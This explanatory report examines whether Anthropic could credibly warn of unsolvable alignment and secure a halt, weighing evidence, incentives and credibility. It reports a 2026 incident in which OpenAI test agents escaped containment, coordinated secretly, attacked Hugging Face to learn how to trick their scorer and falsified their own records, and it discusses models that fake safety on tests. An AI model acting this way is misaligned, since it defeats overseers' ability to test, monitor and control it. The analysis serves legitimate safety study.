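# Could Anthropic's plan to sound the alarm and seek a halt work if AI alignment proves unsolvable?

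## What does Anthropic say it would do if AI cannot be made safe?

Anthropic is an AI company founded in 2021 and based in San Francisco. It develops Claude, a family of AI models that write text and computer code and carry out tasks on a computer, and has sold access to Claude since early 2023. According to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026), the company took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, roughly 13 times as much as a year earlier, and its shares began trading on the stock market that November. Like OpenAI and Google, it is one of a handful of frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far.

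Anthropic's founders thought from the start that the technology they were building might turn out very badly. They gave their reasons in *Core views on AI safety*, an essay published on the company's website on 8 March 2023. In it they compared the likely impact of AI to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, guessed that this impact might arrive within a decade, and admitted that nobody yet knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well.

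That last problem, alignment, is making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when it is more capable than they are. Aligning a system more capable than its developers is the hard part. Developers shape today's models largely by having people or other models judge the output and reinforcing what the judges approve of, which depends on the judges being able to tell good output from bad. Anthropic used chess to explain why that might stop working. A novice has great trouble spotting a grandmaster's bad moves, and people overseeing an AI system much more competent than human experts would be in the novice's position. If the system had goals that conflicted with theirs, they might not notice until it had already done harm.

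### The three scenarios

Anthropic did not claim to know how hard alignment would prove. Its essay placed the difficulty somewhere on a spectrum from very easy to impossible, and divided the spectrum into three scenarios:

- Optimistic: the safety techniques that developers already have are largely sufficient, and the main dangers left are deliberate misuse and social disruption, such as widespread automation and shifts in international power.
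- Intermediate: advanced AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it.
- Pessimistic: safety is essentially unsolvable, because people cannot control a system broadly more intelligent than themselves or dictate its values, and so very advanced AI must not be built at all.

In the first two cases, Anthropic finds techniques, tests them and spreads the ones that work, much like any research company with a strong interest in safety. In the pessimistic scenario, it would have to argue that its own line of business should go no further, which no AI company has ever done.

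### The plan for the pessimistic case

If AI cannot be made safe, Anthropic said its role would be to provide as much evidence as possible that safety techniques cannot prevent serious or catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and then to "sound the alarm". It left the next step to "the world's institutions", which would direct a collective effort towards preventing the development of dangerous AI.

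The evidence was to come from Anthropic's ordinary research, which aimed to find better techniques for making AI systems safe and better ways of finding out how safe a given system is. In a pessimistic world, the first kind of work would keep failing, and Anthropic wrote that this failure would be a key sign that the problem has no solution. The second kind would make the failure visible to outsiders. Anthropic called it "alignment science" and compared it to a red team, a group assigned to attack what colleagues have built. If alignment turned out to be nearly impossible, Anthropic wrote, alignment science would be needed to build "a very strong case for halting the development of advanced AI systems".

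The plan also includes an argument for continuing to develop AI in the meantime. Anthropic held that large models differ in kind from small ones, that some of the most serious dangers may appear only in systems near human level, and that compelling evidence about dangerous large models can probably come only from working with large models. So a company that means to raise the alarm has to stay close to the frontier until it does. Any warning would therefore come from a firm that had spent years building the technology it was warning about, and systems near the dangerous level might already exist by then.

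Anthropic acknowledged that it might not recognize when to sound the alarm. It wrote that the worst scenarios could look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, because a model that passes even very hard safety tests may be safe or may only be pretending to be. Signs of trouble "may be sudden and hard to spot". The company therefore said that people should always assume they may be in a pessimistic or near-pessimistic world unless they have sufficient evidence that they are not. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays one critic's argument that this statement bound Anthropic to behave as though the pessimistic case might be true.

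### The near-pessimistic case

Anthropic also described a milder plan than the pessimistic one. In a "near-pessimistic" scenario, the response could be to put great effort into safety research and halt AI progress while that research continues. A halt here means that all relevant developers stop developing more capable AI, either permanently or until someone shows that going further is safe.

The halt and the argument for it differ between the two cases. If safety is unsolvable, the halt has no end date, and whoever calls for it has to argue that no technique will ever work, including those nobody has thought of yet. In the near-pessimistic world, they only have to argue that present techniques fail, that capabilities are growing too fast for researchers to find better ones, and that more time would help. That is easier to support with evidence, and easier for a government or a competitor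 to accept because development could resume. But a temporary halt also requires some way to decide when research has succeeded, which a permanent one does not.

Neither version would ban all AI. Anthropic refers to "very advanced" and "dangerous" systems, and the pessimistic scenario is defined by systems broadly more capable than people. Read literally, the plan would let companies keep selling their existing, weaker models. The essay doesn't specify which systems would be covered or who would decide.

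In the thread *Anthropic's core views on AI safety* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, one reader argued that Anthropic had the burden of proof backwards. The reader thought the near-pessimistic response, halting while research continues, was right in every scenario except those that are obviously or almost obviously optimistic. The objection has some force, because Anthropic had just told people to assume the worst until shown otherwise. But Anthropic had also claimed in the essay that much of the necessary research is impossible without more capable models. On that view, an early halt would also stop the research that could end the halt.

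### What the plan leaves out

As a statement of intent the plan is clear enough. As a procedure it has four gaps.

Anthropic named no trigger for moving from research to sounding the alarm, such as a test result, a number of failed techniques or a length of time without progress. A LessWrong reader asked whether a dangerous ability such as deception might jump suddenly from one model to the next. The company said it expected some continuity, since even abrupt changes had tended to unfold over a tenfold increase in computing power, but it would not rule out extremely abrupt ones. A trigger would therefore have to work whether dangerous abilities emerged gradually or suddenly.

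The essay also doesn't name who would make the decision. Its "we" could be the chief executive, the board or the research staff, and these people might well disagree. The company's structure does not settle who would decide. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the shareholder vote, while a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors.

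Anthropic does not say whom it would warn beyond "the world's institutions", which might mean the United States government, the United Nations, rival companies or the public. The choice matters because a public warning can start a panic or a political movement, while a confidential warning to a government can lead to a secret programme. One LessWrong reader, bothered by the gap, drafted a paragraph to fill it and noted that its contents were invented. In the draft, Anthropic would build relationships and secure channels between AI developers so that evidence of danger reached the right people in industry and government. Jack Clark, who led Anthropic's policy team, explained in the same thread that the essay was already long and that he had not found an elegant way to fit policy in. He said his team had not yet published an overview of its work but hoped to do so that year.

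The fourth and most important gap is that Anthropic did not explicitly promise in the plan to stop its own work. It came closest when it wrote that in a pessimistic world "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems", where "we" seems to mean humanity. It also announced that it would soon commit to developing models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. Those commitments became the Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing catastrophic risk from its models, first issued in September 2023. Such rules can lead to a unilateral stop, in which one company stops developing more capable models whatever its rivals do, but they cannot produce a halt, because they bind nobody else. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in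 November 2026 that "we would stop" if the company ceased to believe that safe AI was possible. In the same sentence, he called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible.

Some readers thought these omissions pointed to a larger problem. In *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the essay, Matuschak complained that the essay didn't discuss anyone's incentives, including those of founders, funders, employees and the company as a whole, although all of them would face strong pressure to speed up. He also found nothing on how Anthropic's conduct would affect other laboratories or how it would deal with governments. The last step of the pessimistic plan depends on all three.

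### What Anthropic told readers in 2023

The LessWrong thread produced the most detailed early account of how Anthropic was preparing. A reader asked how likely the company thought each scenario was, what evidence it had, and what it was doing to prepare for a world in which AI progress had to halt.

Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder known for his research on the inner workings of neural networks, replied but declined to give an official probability for each scenario. He wrote that views inside the company ranged from very pessimistic to optimistic, and that on average they were close to "a uniform prior over possibilities", meaning that staff treated the possibilities as about equally likely because little evidence yet favoured any of them. With three scenarios, that gives the pessimistic one a probability of about a third. Olah used that figure as a hypothetical and called a 33% chance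 "absolutely terrifying". He added that nobody should create a potentially catastrophic system without very compelling evidence against the pessimistic scenario.

On preparation, he wrote that the first goal was simply to be able to recognise a pessimistic scenario, and the next was to generate evidence that could persuade the world. He pointed to several lines of research:

- mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a model's internal computations what it is doing, which he called a high-risk, high-reward bet that might not pay off in time;
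- tests for dangerous behaviour, including attempts to catch models trying to deceive people before they are good at it, and the deliberate creation of small models with a known flaw so that researchers can study it safely;
- work on why models generalise from their training in the way they do.

He also conceded that Anthropic's research was, for the moment, in some ways more focused on the optimistic scenarios. He reasoned that the next researcher would probably achieve the most by raising the chance of a good outcome from, say, 20% to 30% in a world where the problem is tractable. He expected the number of projects aimed at the pessimistic case to grow.

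Olah's answer is candid but covers only part of the question. The reader had asked about halting AI progress, and every item on Olah's list concerns detecting the problem or proving that it exists. He did not mention agreements with competitors, proposals to governments or arrangements inside Anthropic for ending a training programme. Another participant in the thread concluded, more harshly, that Anthropic was using the pessimistic scenario to justify building larger models so that it could sound the alarm, while explaining little about how the alarm would work and making no binding commitments. Anthropic may still have prepared for a halt, since it also had a policy team, and Clark wrote in the thread that many of its talks and ideas were already public. But Clark had not yet published the overview he hoped to, so outsiders looking for plans for a halt would have had to search through those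 scattered pieces.

A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Anthropic's essay asked whether the company would follow if OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, shut down or voluntarily slowed their progress. Nobody answered in the six comments there.

### Four conditions

For the plan to succeed in a pessimistic world, Anthropic first has to realise that it is in one. Suppose it does. Four further things then have to happen:

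1. People outside the company believe the warning.
2. Rival developers stop.
3. Governments enforce the halt, for as long as the danger lasts.
4. Anthropic stops too.

Plans with several necessary steps are more likely to fail than they look. If each condition had a 50% chance of holding and none affected the others, the chance that all four hold would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. The 50% is an arbitrary figure used for illustration, and nobody has measured any of these probabilities.

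The assumption of independence is also false, and the error can be large. The correct calculation multiplies the chance that people believe the warning by the chance that governments act if people believe it, then by the chance that rivals stop if both happen, and so on. Each later chance may be far from 50% given the earlier conditions. A government order could make the rivals' consent unnecessary. A company that would never give up its products voluntarily may still obey a law, and the same law would bind Anthropic. If an order were certain to stop every developer, the second and fourth conditions would follow from the third, and the illustrative figure would rise from 6% to 25%.

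That is a generous assumption, since a government can directly order only the companies within its reach, and frontier developers work in more than one country. If the first condition fails, the others also tend to fail, because officials who dismiss the warning are unlikely to issue an order and rivals who dismiss it have little reason to stop voluntarily. A bad enough disaster could persuade people who didn't believe the warning, but the warning is meant to bring about a halt before a disaster happens.

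## What evidence could convince outsiders that alignment has failed?

If people at Anthropic became convinced that alignment is impossible, they would have to persuade outsiders of a claim that is unusually hard to demonstrate.

### Proving a negative

An experiment can rule out only the technique it tested, on the model it tested, while the claim that alignment is impossible also covers techniques nobody has tried. Physicists can reject designs for perpetual-motion machines without building them because such machines would break a well-established law, but alignment researchers have no such law. In the pessimistic scenario, Anthropic described the impossibility as "simply an empirical fact". The case for it would have to rest on accumulated failures, and a sceptic could always ask for another attempt.

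Good test results would not prove that alignment had succeeded, because a model may pass by pretending to be safe. Anthropic expected its research, if it went well, to produce models that pass even "honeypot" tests, which tempt a model to misbehave. The company might therefore have to call for a halt while its own published test results look excellent.

Reassuring results have already made some specialists less worried. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reported in March 2026 that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, had cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Adrià Garriga-Alonso had quit his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. He argued that models absorb human values from the text they train on, and that capabilities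 grow smoothly enough for developers to learn from many failures. Anthropic would have to persuade people like these, who already know the research well.

### What each kind of evidence shows

**Failure as models grow.** If a technique works on one generation of models, works less well on the next and then stops working, researchers have a trend, which is stronger evidence than a single failure. The leaders of OpenAI's alignment team predicted something like this in 2023, writing that "our current alignment techniques will not scale to superintelligence" (quoted in Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*). They concluded the field needed breakthroughs, and AI companies kept building larger models. One of those leaders, Jan Leike, now runs Anthropic's Alignment Science team and has said that models are becoming more aligned with each version. He doesn't think researchers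 are ready to align systems smarter than people, but the trend he describes is the opposite of the one Anthropic would need to show.

Other researchers see less progress. Redwood Research is a non-profit that studies how to use AI systems safely when they may be misaligned. In April 2026, its *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argued that the usual remedies, such as training a model to have a good character, do not fix the misalignment in practice. But the author mostly blamed poor training incentives, which arise because developers reward work that is hard to grade correctly. The author wasn't sure how much misalignment would remain with perfect incentives.

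That uncertainty lets a sceptic argue that the failure is a fixable bug. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell*, compares alignment to aviation safety. Engineers have no grand theory of why aeroplanes crash. They find metal fatigue in an engine, require inspections and move on to the next problem. On this view, a long list of failed techniques doesn't show that alignment is unsolvable, because each failure can be fixed.

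Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, answers with a parable. Demons enslave Decker and beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape, until he stops doing either. They then plan to make a million copies of him with superhuman strength. Decker has learned what the demons punish, but that gives him no reason to stay obedient once he is stronger than they are. The two men disagree about whether a correction that works on a weak system still works when the system could overpower the people correcting it, and experiments on weak systems can't settle that.

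Researchers can deliberately produce misalignment in a model and then test whether known techniques remove it. They call such models "model organisms", after species like fruit flies that biologists study because they are easy to work with. Such a demonstration can show that a behaviour is possible and that a particular remedy fails against it. Sceptics can reply that the test is contrived, because the researchers went looking for the flaw and arranged the conditions for it. Anthropic raised a version of this doubt in 2023, when it asked whether a model that acts deceptively is merely repeating something from its training text. It also said it would train dangerous traits only into models too weak to do serious harm. That precaution is sensible, but it means that the safest demonstrations provide the least evidence about models that could do serious harm.

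Anthropic hoped that mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, would one day let researchers audit a model much as programmers review code. It said that telling a trustworthy model from one pretending to be trustworthy was nearly impossible with other methods but "merely very difficult" with this one. An interpretability finding would therefore address the ambiguity of good test results, which both kinds of model can produce. But a legislator could not check a claim about a network's internal computations, and an independent scientist would need deep access to the model to repeat the work. Even someone who accepted the finding could argue that a model trained differently would not have the flaw.

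Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, has argued that a model's observed behaviour is likely to be easier to understand and more persuasive than most other evidence. A real incident also has a date and a victim, and nobody staged it to make a point. But several things usually go wrong at once, so a sceptic can blame whichever is easiest to fix. In the events of July 2026, for example, sceptics could blame many different failures.

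### The Hugging Face attack

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an internal test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion five days earlier without knowing whose models were responsible. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers considered it the first real-world case of AI escaping its developer's control, although the immediate consequences were limited.

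The most detailed outside account comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and they spent six days at OpenAI with Greenblatt. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks using software tools. Each had to break into a piece of test software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. The investigators found that:

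- about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week;
- about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face;
- the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually ones to which OpenAI had accidentally given impossible tasks;
- agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they expected it to help the group's efforts to cheat;
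- the main motive seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that agents could trick it into passing them.

That last finding corrected the first reports, including Fortune (2026), which wrote the day after the disclosure that the models had intended to steal the answers to their test. The agents already had a general way of producing the answers, but they expected the scorer to reject an answer obtained by cheating. The difference matters for alignment because stealing answers is an ordinary shortcut, whereas corrupting a scorer undermines developers' ability to find out how their models behave. Some agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not people.

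The investigation's narrow terms limited it mainly to 7 to 13 July and excluded OpenAI's planned remedies. They also let OpenAI remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators wrote that, apart from redactions noted in the text, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report called these terms extremely restrictive and wanted the access and editorial independence that government investigators have after an air crash. Platformer pointed out that OpenAI didn't have to make even this much public.

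### Rival readings of the attack

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the attack and the growing use of AI to build more capable AI had convinced him that the whole industry should slow down. He conceded that the attack did minimal damage but argued that more capable agents with the same degree of misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, and said explicitly that he did not mean a halt. He believed an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, which assumes that the problem can be solved.

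Others blamed the test, for which OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability to attack software. Playtech's *Agenții OpenAI au atacat Hugging Face, dar nu s-au răzvrătit*, a Romanian article based on reporting by The Register, cites the security researcher Renato Marinho's view that the result measures the upper limit of the models' technical ability, in a scenario built to make them find and exploit weaknesses. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted by Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, said that the agent had not gone rogue, because it did what OpenAI had asked, though it cheated to do so.

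Woodward was speaking five weeks before the investigators published their findings. The reduced safeguards explain why the models were willing to attack software at all, but not why hundreds of agents attacked a company that had no part in the test, despite recognising that this was out of bounds. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledged the reduced safeguards and still called the models' actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

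A third group saw a failure of containment. In *When the sandbox won't hold*, Ramesh (2026) reported engineering professor Daniel Alabi's view that OpenAI should have reassessed the model as its abilities and tools changed, instead of relying on one assessment at the start of the test. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) wrote in October that OpenAI had not properly restricted its agents and that the facts did not justify the level of panic. If this group is right, the remedy is better security, which engineers already know a good deal about.

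Researchers interviewed in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026) doubted that better security alone would prevent a repeat. The blogger thezvi argued in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* that a simple configuration mistake could not explain the attack, because OpenAI had kept patching the test environment and the model had kept finding new ways out. A secure test environment limits the harm a model can do, but it does not align the model.

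The "one careless company" reply has held up less well. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* noted that Anthropic and Meta soon revealed that their own models had reached outside networks during internal tests, in what appear to be smaller incidents. Amodei urged every frontier developer to act as if the attack had happened to it, but some of his own staff may not see it that way. According to thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, much of Anthropic believes it will muddle through because it runs its operations better than its rivals.

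None of these people, even the most alarmed, took the attack as proof that alignment is impossible. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, wrote that, to her, the attack felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, compared with the cheating known six months earlier. Her judgement is about danger and leaves open whether a solution exists. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety company Apollo Research, told CBS News that "the world currently doesn't know how to build these systems safely", and his "currently" also leaves room for a solution. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as in this case, and a truly rogue one that has escaped its servers and is working to evade human control.

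Proof may not be necessary, however, because people can support a slowdown without any view on whether alignment is solvable. By October, after the attack and an Anthropic researcher's much-publicised resignation, thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* was citing a poll in which nearly 8 in 10 Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development, though in separate polling AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters. A campaign for a temporary halt could build on this public support, but a permanent halt would need support that survives every later announcement of a promising new technique.

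### Would catching a model persuade its developer to stop?

Anthropic would need to convince rival developers, among others, and the most direct evidence they will see comes from their own models. In *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option*, Buck Shlegeris, Redwood Research's chief executive, wrote that even strong evidence that a model had tried to escape would not necessarily make a company withdraw it. The company might have a defensible reason to keep using the model, such as believing that it helps reduce a greater danger from other companies' models despite its flaws. The company might also carry on without a good reason, though Shlegeris thought it plausible that it would at least put far more resources into the problem.

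He and his colleagues also described the least that a reasonable company should do if it finds that a model in normal use is seriously trying to escape or sabotage research. It should tell the public and halt almost all use of every model of similar or greater capability. It should resume only if independent safety experts with no conflict of interest judge that resuming is the best way to reduce risk. Shlegeris guessed that companies would do less.

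OpenAI's conduct in 2026 mostly supports his view. It disclosed the attack, let in outside investigators and temporarily paused some of its training, but it was releasing its most advanced model less than two months after the disclosure. The investigators had no mandate to judge whether OpenAI should release it. An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while. If so, OpenAI continued its work after repeatedly seeing its models misbehave, and the public learned of the problem only after the models had broken into another company.

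The comparison is imperfect, because Shlegeris was writing about models that secretly work against their developer, while the agents in July were trying to pass a test. A company might react more strongly if it caught a model hiding from its staff. The attack did change some minds, which is consistent with Greenblatt's point about observed behaviour. Amodei wrote that slowing AI had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time, and that the attack had helped persuade him that it now did. But he was persuaded to slow down, not to halt, and Anthropic also released a more advanced model that September.

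### Evidence that would be harder to dismiss

After the attack, METR called for independent investigations into the causes of such behaviour. According to The Decoder, it wanted to know whether investigators could trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs, and whether the developer's planned remedies would reliably remove the cause. If the behaviour disappeared once OpenAI corrected a few badly designed training tasks, those who called it a fixable bug would be right. If it returned in more capable models after each correction, that view would be harder to defend.

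To answer the other replies too, a strong case would need to show the same failure at several companies, both in tests and in ordinary use, with outside researchers free to publish what they found. Anthropic could help by announcing in advance which results it would count as failure, so that nobody could accuse it of reinterpreting a setback later. Even then, Anthropic would have made only the near-pessimistic case. To accept that no technique will ever work, outsiders would have to trust Anthropic's judgement about research that nobody has done.

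Collecting this evidence would also take time. METR expects a full investigation of one incident to last weeks or months, and establishing a pattern across companies and model generations would take far longer. In August, Cotra thought that within six months agents would probably be able to run their own hidden operation inside an AI company. She also doubted that the next warning would be as clear as the one in July. The July agents left investigators so much evidence partly because they were trying to fool an automated scorer, and later agents might focus on fooling people.

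## Would a warning be believed from a company that sells AI?

Few outsiders will study the evidence themselves. Most will hear that Anthropic has given up hope of making advanced AI safe, and will have to decide how much to trust a company that makes its money selling AI.

### When an interested party's warning carries weight

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by sending it and the listener cannot check it. Cheap talk can still be informative when speaker and listener want the same thing. For example, a passenger who tells the driver to turn left has no reason to lie. The listener learns less as the speaker's interests diverge from the listener's, because the speaker might say the same thing whether or not it was true.

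A statement against interest carries more weight because the speaker loses if people believe it. Someone who distrusts tobacco executives should still take notice when one admits that smoking kills. A costly signal is an act that persuades because someone insincere would lose too much by doing it. In economist Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, a degree can impress employers even if the student learned nothing useful, as long as less able students find it harder to earn. A company's expensive gesture is therefore weak evidence of sincerity if an insincere company would also find it worth the money.

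A sceptic could call Anthropic's warning self-serving even if it came with a call to stop developing advanced AI. Such a call would seem to go against an AI company's interests, since its investors have paid for years of growth. But the halt in Anthropic's plan would still let companies sell their existing models, and a company that was ahead when the halt began would stay ahead because its rivals couldn't release new ones. To answer the sceptic, Anthropic would also have to give up something that an insincere company would keep.

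### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence, shows roughly how much the speaker's motives matter. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and an 80% chance that Anthropic would warn of it if it were. In 1,000 such cases, the danger would be real in 100, and Anthropic would warn in 80 of those. It might also warn in some of the other 900, where there is no danger. An outsider who hears a warning has to judge whether it more likely reflects a real danger or is a false alarm.

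| Chance of a warning when there is no danger | Warnings in the 900 safe worlds | Warnings in the 100 dangerous worlds | Chance that the danger is real, given a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 360 | 80 | 80 ÷ 440 = 18% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 80 ÷ 260 = 31% |
| 5% | 45 | 80 | 80 ÷ 125 = 64% |
| 1% | 9 | 80 | 80 ÷ 89 = 90% |

These inputs are all illustrative. Even if Anthropic never missed a real danger, the result in the top row would rise only from 18% to 22%. A company earns credibility mainly by not raising false alarms. Outsiders will lean towards the top row's assumptions if the company's past warnings came to nothing or if it can make money by warning.

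Even 18% is nearly double the outsider's starting point, and an 18% chance of catastrophe might well justify drastic action. But a government will probably want to see a higher probability before stopping the fastest-growing part of its economy.

### The charge that fear sells

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, made the best-known accusation in October 2025. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quoted him as saying that Anthropic was pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture usually means that an industry has got its regulator to serve the industry's interests. In Sacks's version, Anthropic frightens governments into passing strict rules that only it can easily follow, which would shut out start-ups and freely available models.

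Jack Clark, whose post had prompted the attack, called it "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The investor Reid Hoffman also defended Anthropic, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

The argument resumed in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker appeared on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that Baker blamed Amodei for feeding the public's dislike of AI, which Baker said was making business harder for AI companies. This conflicts somewhat with the charge that the warnings are marketing, because warnings that drive customers and voters away would hurt the company. Both complaints can be true only if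 the warnings hurt the industry as a whole while helping Anthropic against its competitors.

Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones, and that many of the rules it has backed exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget. His answer is reasonable for companies that plan to stay small, but less convincing for a challenger trying to reach the frontier. As the blog Tech Trenches points out, such a challenger would face the same testing requirements as Anthropic with a fraction of the money.

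Amodei is aware that people may doubt his sincerity. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he promised substantial financial backing for Anthropic's proposals on AI testing and job losses, and called them "first steps to signal our seriousness". But a company seeking regulatory capture would also spend money on legislation, so the promise does not show whether Anthropic is sincere.

Tech Trenches also compares the dates of Anthropic's warnings with those of its launches and fundraising. Clark co-wrote an essay on AI systems that build themselves three days after the company confidentially filed to sell shares, and Amodei's September essay on slowing down came out ten days before a new model. The blogger admits having no proof that the timing was deliberate. Anthropic launched products or raised money so often in 2026 that almost any warning would have come close to one of these events.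 Developers also discover new dangers in new models, so honest warnings would cluster around launches too. The pattern is about as likely whether or not the warnings are honest, so by the logic of the table it should change few minds.

Anthropic's private lobbying is more revealing. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the draft allowed only the Commerce Department to ask a judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of it causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The draft would also have overridden some state rules on AI safety, though an Anthropic policy lead soon said that the company would revise that part. Officials who compare this draft with Amodei's essays could conclude that Anthropic is less worried than it sounds, or that it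 asked for what it thought Congress might pass.

### GPT-2, the warning people remember

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several plausible paragraphs of English, but released only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in stages over the next nine months and the complete model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Amodei led the research team that built GPT-2, as Tech Trenches notes, and Clark was OpenAI's policy director. Both left to help found Anthropic.

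OpenAI had described the staged release as an experiment in responsible publishing and said only that misuse was possible. A nine-month wait was a modest precaution against a risk nobody could measure. But critics remember OpenAI as having called its model too dangerous to release, and GPT-2 is weak by today's standards. To outsiders, a precaution that proves unnecessary looks the same as a false alarm. A sceptic who counts GPT-2 as a false alarm will put Anthropic's founders nearer the top row of the table.

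### Claude Mythos Preview

The best test so far of whether people would believe Anthropic came on 7 April 2026, when the company announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could outperform all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

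Anthropic gave outsiders ways to check this. It described three findings that the software's maintainers had already fixed:

- a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, which let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it;
- a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem;
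- several flaws in Linux, the system that runs most of the world's servers, which the model combined to take complete control of a machine.

Anthropic published cryptographic hashes for many flaws that were still unfixed. A hash is a short code computed from a document that reveals nothing about the document's contents. Once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company already had the details in April.

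Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix their systems before attackers had anything comparable. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations. It also published a 244-page model card, a document on the model's abilities and risks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never before published a model card for a model it was not offering commercially.

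Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported at the start of June that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and that about 150 more organisations would join them. Anthropic still had no safeguards strong enough for a general release, and it expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. A week later it released a successor, Mythos 5. In an October post relayed by Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

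If that is right, Anthropic made a real sacrifice, though it also benefited. The announcement brought enormous publicity, and partners who used up their credits could then pay for the model. The credits also cost Anthropic less than their list price if it charges more than its computing costs. A company that wanted only attention might have held back its best product for a few weeks. It is harder to see why it would do so for four months while competing with OpenAI, though only Anthropic knows how much of that time it would have needed anyway.

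### Who checked, and who acted

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran its own evaluation. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises in breaking into a system to retrieve a hidden code. No model could complete any of these before April 2025. The institute also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It did not complete a second simulation built around industrial equipment. A newer version of Mythos later completed both, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

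The institute's simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it cautioned that it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

Sceptics still suspected exaggeration, and in June the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about 15 tests, most of them measuring how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

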